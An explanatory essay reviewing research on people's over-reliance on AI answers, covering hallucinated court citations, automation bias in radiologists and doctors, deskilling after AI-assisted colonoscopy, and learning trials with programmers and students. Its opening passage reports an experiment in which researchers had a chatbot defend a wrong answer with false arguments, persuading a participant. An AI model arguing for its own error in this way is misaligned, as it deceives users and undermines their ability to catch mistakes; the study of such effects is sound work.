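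Nine people on the survival task stopped for a long time, then typed and rewrote a question to the chatbot, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" They had noticed a problem, but they raised it with the chatbot that had made the error. The researchers had instructed the model to defend its ranking, for example by claiming that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited. One participant described arguing with the model and wrote that "it convinced me".

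Asking the model again took some effort and had almost no chance of revealing the error, because the model was generating arguments for its own answer. An ordinary chatbot might have responded that the answer was wrong, but its reply still would not have been independent evidence.

Each task had a 15-minute limit, and the researchers told people to use the model, so those who copied heavily may have done so more from haste than from trust. The researchers also inferred people's thinking partly from clicks. The logs show what people with high over-reliance tended to do, but not whether pasting less or reading the task first would have made them more accurate.

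### Invented cases in court filings

Legal citations are a useful test of whether people check, because looking one up is quick. A citation identifies a particular court decision, and anyone with access to the records can see whether that decision exists. Hicks (2026) describes free tools for this in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Yet people still file documents that cite cases an AI system invented.

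Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-hallucinated material in legal filings. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by that date, with more than five weeks to go. Charlotin credits the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think the total is large "all things considered".

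Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, or where to look one up, so checking is harder for them than for a lawyer. Charlotin's database is also a limited measure, because it includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed and is not meant to count every fake citation.

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, decided by the Delaware Court of Chancery on 13 November 2026, a lawyer failed to check even after a warning. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a brief that cited real cases but included quotations that did not exist. After learning of this, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed what the courts had decided. This happened even though the firm had written rules on AI and had trained over 200 staff, and the lawyer led its AI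 subcommittee. The court imposed the $2,500 sanction on the lawyer alone.

The cases were real, so looking up their names would not have exposed this error. Someone had to open the decisions and read them, which takes longer. But by the time of the correction, the lawyer knew that the quotations were false and had good reason to doubt the text around them, so the accuracy of AI models could not justify skipping a check then. Masnick reported a similar failure on the website Techdirt in June 2026. Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had cited fake cases, and their corrected brief contained more.

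Before any warning, whether checking citations is worth a lawyer's time depends on how often fake ones are penalised. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each with a 1% chance of being invented, and looking one up takes two minutes. Checking them all takes 40 minutes, and there is an 18% chance that at least one is fake. For a lawyer who charges $300 an hour, a $2,500 penalty equals 500 minutes of work. If every brief with a fake citation led to that penalty, checking would avoid an average loss of 91 minutes' work, more than the 40 minutes it takes. If only one in ten did, the average loss avoided would be nine minutes' work, and a lawyer who cared only about the penalty would not check.

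The other side and the court would still have to spend time finding the error. Courts can make the person who caused it pay for some of that time. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found the false citations. Courts can also require the check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to court rules under which filers must verify that the authorities they cite exist.

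Readers of a scientific paper often have no reason to look up a citation, whereas an opponent in court usually does. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented. Journals and the moderators of preprints (papers posted before peer review) caught only a fraction of these. An author who looked up each reference would probably have found most of the invented ones, but leaving them in largely harms later readers.

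### What records of ordinary use would have to show

Court cases show that some people skip quick checks, but not how often this happens. A filing enters the database only after someone has found a problem, while a lawyer who looks up every citation and deletes the fake ones leaves no public record. The experiments include people who checked, but the planted errors, low stakes and visible search buttons make the results a poor guide to how often people check at work.

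Better evidence would come from a random sample of the answers people use in their ordinary work, collected with their consent. Experts would decide afterwards which answers were right. For each answer, researchers would record whether the person doubted it, whether they consulted an independent source, whether that revealed an error, and what they finally did. Browser logs could capture some of this, but researchers would have to ask people briefly afterwards about checks they made from memory or by asking a colleague. They would also need to estimate how long a check would have taken, how likely it was to find an error, how much harm an error would have done, and whom it would have affected.

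They could then compare the error rate with the break-even rate, which is the effort a check takes divided by the product of the loss avoided when it finds an error and its chance of finding an error if there is one. In the four-minute example, this is 8%. If the unchecked answers people used were wrong 12% of the time, some skipped checks would have been worth making. If the answers they checked were wrong only 2% of the time, some of those checks would have been wasted effort.

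The comparison should separate losses to the person using the model from losses to others. If most unchecked errors were in answers that were hard to test or mattered little, people would mostly be saving effort sensibly, and easier checks would help them more than reminders to think. If people also left errors unchecked when a test took a minute and they themselves stood to lose a great deal, that would be much better evidence of cognitive surrender. If the unchecked errors were easy to find but mainly harmed others, that would point to a problem with incentives, which employers and courts can change.

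## Do expertise and practice protect the person who checks?

Someone who decides to check an answer still has to recognise the error. Discussions of this ability often mix three claims: that experts catch more of a model's errors than beginners do, that people trained in AI use catch more than untrained people, and that regular use of AI weakens this ability compared with continuing to work without it. All three could be true, but each comparison has to be made separately.

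### Experts and beginners

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale. Beside each image they saw a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | AI accuracy above which the pair does worse than the AI alone (calculated) |
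|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

The two middle columns are the keep rate and the repair rate. The most experienced group repaired more than twice as many errors as the least experienced, with about the same keep rate. But even the very experienced radiologists failed to correct most of the AI's errors, and they could improve on the AI only if it was right less than about 72% of the time. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because the AI was wrong far more often than real products are and no patient depended on the ratings.

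Specialists can also miss what an AI fails to point out. The same review reports a small study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI's prompts and 39% with them.

Outside medicine, Shaw and Nave found that people who did better on a reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong advice. An expert can also reach an answer independently and notice when the AI's is different, but loses this advantage by looking only where the AI points.

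### Twenty hours of training

A doctor can know a lot about medicine but little about how language models fail, and courses in AI use try to fill that gap. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.

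The doctors had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
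| Right top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If the planted errors did not lower scores on the three sound cases, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on the three flawed ones. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. If only those who did lost points, they lost about 40 on each flawed case. That is a large loss, because the score also gives credit for plausible alternatives, evidence and next steps, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025).

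So trained doctors can still be misled, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because both groups had it. If untrained doctors would have lost 30 points, the course cut the damage by more than half. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference. To find out, researchers would need four groups, trained and untrained doctors with and without planted errors, and could then calculate

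protection from training = loss among untrained doctors − loss among trained doctors

Comparing the two groups with error-free advice would also show whether training makes doctors reject good recommendations. If the model is usually right, that harm could outweigh the protection. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* can't show the effect of training because all 60 doctors in the trial had training in AI. The later trial of warning cues by Qazi and colleagues has the same limitation.

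### Bainbridge's argument about practice

The worry that automation erodes skill long predates language models. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about the operators of industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to take over when something goes wrong. Handling these unusual situations takes more skill than routine control, but people keep a skill by using it, and the machine now does the routine work that gave operators practice.

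Bainbridge added that people can't watch a display closely for long when almost nothing happens on it. The next generation of operators will also lack the skills that the first operators of an automated plant gained from years of manual control. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Someone who writes 200 memos a year without AI works through 200 problems. With a model that gets 98% of them right, the same person reads 200 answers, four of them wrong, and may not notice the errors. How much practice they lose depends on how they check. An analyst still practises analysis when opening the court filing and working out the order of events, but not when only correcting the wording and pasting in the paragraph.

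Lost skill may not reduce average accuracy much. If a reviewer's repair rate falls from 50% to 30%, accuracy with that model falls by 0.4 percentage points (2% × 20 points). The loss matters more if one of the remaining errors could kill a patient, or if people have to work when the AI is unavailable.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

*Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI routinely. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland. The AI was an image detector that marks possible growths on the live video, not a language model, and it gave no diagnosis or argument.

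The researchers counted how often 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies done without AI. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) in the three months before the centres introduced the AI detector to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

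Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that after the detector arrived, the centres randomly chose which colonoscopies would use it. This makes it less likely that the later unaided procedures were simply the easier ones. But nobody randomly chose which endoscopists would start using AI, and no comparison group carried on without it, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the fall in detection. A change in the mix of patients could have mattered a great deal, since HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

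Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any ability. They may have got used to waiting for the detector's marks and searched less carefully on days without it, a habit that a reminder might correct. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts.

Other studies of colonoscopy are more encouraging. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls longer-term data from Okumura and colleagues a "reassuring signal". Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six people.

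A loss of unaided skill could also be worth accepting. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two randomised trials in which a detector, when in use, raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma by about 9 points in one trial and 14 in the other. If the smaller gain and the six-point loss in unaided detection are taken at face value, a centre would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as it used AI in more than about 40% of its procedures.

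### Programmers who learned with an assistant

A detector leaves most of the work to the endoscopist, but a language model can do the whole task, so it could take away more practice. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study done for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this with 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. A few minutes later, they all took a quiz without AI.

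The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs to check a model's work. Anthropic suggests that the engineers without AI learned to find faults by running into more errors and fixing them.

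The researchers also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 engineers by how they had used the assistant.

| What the engineers did | Number | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix the faults | 4 | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% |
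| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |

The groups in the last three rows average 69%, weighted by size, which is about the same as the engineers who had no AI. This fits the idea that people can use AI without losing the practice. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more able or curious. The groups are also very small.

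### Trials in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite overall effect. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of the students, chosen at random, could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the group without AI access scored 56.3% and the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later the difference was 3.9 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

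Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. Students in the AI group broke the rules more often during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second test.

AI may have helped because it led students to spend less of their fixed time writing and more of it reading and searching. What they asked it for also seems to have mattered. Students who used AI mainly for explanations kept most of their advantage a week later. Those who had it write for them handed in much better essays in the first session, but their unaided essays a week later were no better than the control group's. Judging by the percentages in the paper, only about six students had AI write for them.

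Better evidence comes from trials that randomly steer people towards one kind of use. Contractor and Reyes found six such trials, and in four of them, steering people to do more of the thinking raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The best-known trial, by Bastani and colleagues, had about 1,000 high-school pupils. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reports that pupils with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Pupils whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did even better in practice and did not do detectably worse on the exam.

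Law students have also benefited. Midwest Frontier AI describes a trial with about 100 of them at the University of Minnesota, which compared using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start with using it only for a final edit. Students who used it early did better later even after losing access, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*

### From a short task to a lasting loss

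These trials mostly measure how much people learn, while Bainbridge was concerned with people who stop using a skill they already have. The engineers in Anthropic's study had no prior knowledge of Trio to lose. Their low scores are a reason to worry about how the next generation of checkers will learn, but they are little evidence of whether today's experts will get worse.

A low score after AI use doesn't necessarily mean a loss of skill. Grace Liu's *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading tasks. Participants did better while they had AI, but without it they then did worse and were more likely to give up than people who had never had it. Someone who gives up may still be able to solve the problem, and persistence might return after a few days of ordinary work. But people who keep giving up get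 less practice, so a temporary drop in effort could lead to a lasting loss of skill.

Some effects last for weeks. Fan cites a study by Barcaui in which 120 people learned either with a chatbot or by traditional study. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. The test measured what people retained after learning something once, which is different from the effect of using AI every day.

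The trial closest to regular professional use involved patent lawyers. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) describes a plan to give two thirds of the lawyers training and an AI tool for their daily work, and to test everyone at the start and three months later. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises the results. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used the tool outperformed senior lawyers who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than other juniors, but more of them scored either poorly or well. Some juniors may have learned faster with AI, while others may have let it replace their practice.

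This result counts against the simplest version of Bainbridge's argument, since the most experienced lawyers were better at working alone after three months of regular use. It isn't conclusive, because three months may be too short for an established skill to fade, and the lawyers received training along with the tool.

Only observational records cover longer periods. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, and instead looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. In the years after ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs of AI use gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear difference among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Those users may have practised with AI instead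 of handing the problems over to it, but they may also differ in talent and motivation.

### A trial long enough to tell

Results produced with AI can't show whether expertise and practice protect the person who checks, because those results may improve while skill declines. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers a mathematics platform for eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Fan notes that scores over that period rose on unsupervised work and fell on supervised tests. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who solved logic puzzles with AI did worse later without it than their earlier scores suggested, while people who never asked for AI did better than theirs suggested.

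Fan therefore proposes a trial that randomly varies whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an assessment of the person's own attempt. With participants' consent, it would link their records of AI use to tests they take without AI. To find out whether skilled checkers stay skilled, the trial would have to include people who are already good at the work and follow them for years.

Hospitals, for example, could randomly assign experienced doctors to three groups for two years. The first group would see a language model's diagnosis in every case, the second would work through one case in five without the model, and the third would never use it. If hospitals refused to keep doctors away from AI for that long, comparing the first two groups would still test whether regular practice without the model protects skill. Trainees would need separate groups because they are still acquiring the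 skill.

Every six months, all the doctors would diagnose some cases alone and review the model's answers to others. Those answers should include some of the model's real mistakes, so that researchers could track the repair rate as well as unaided accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the repair rate from 50% to 40%, each group would need to judge about 390 wrong answers. At ten per doctor, that means 39 doctors in each group, or perhaps twice as many if judgements by the same doctor tend to be alike.

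At the end, everyone would work without AI for a month and then repeat the tests. If the doctors who had used AI in every case had fallen behind but caught up within the month, a short refresher would be enough. If they were still behind, and the doctors who had regularly handled some cases unaided were not, hospitals would have good reason to set aside some cases for practice without AI. Doctors might also get worse at diagnosing alone but remain just as good at catching the model's errors, in which case they would need the lost skill mainly when the model was unavailable.
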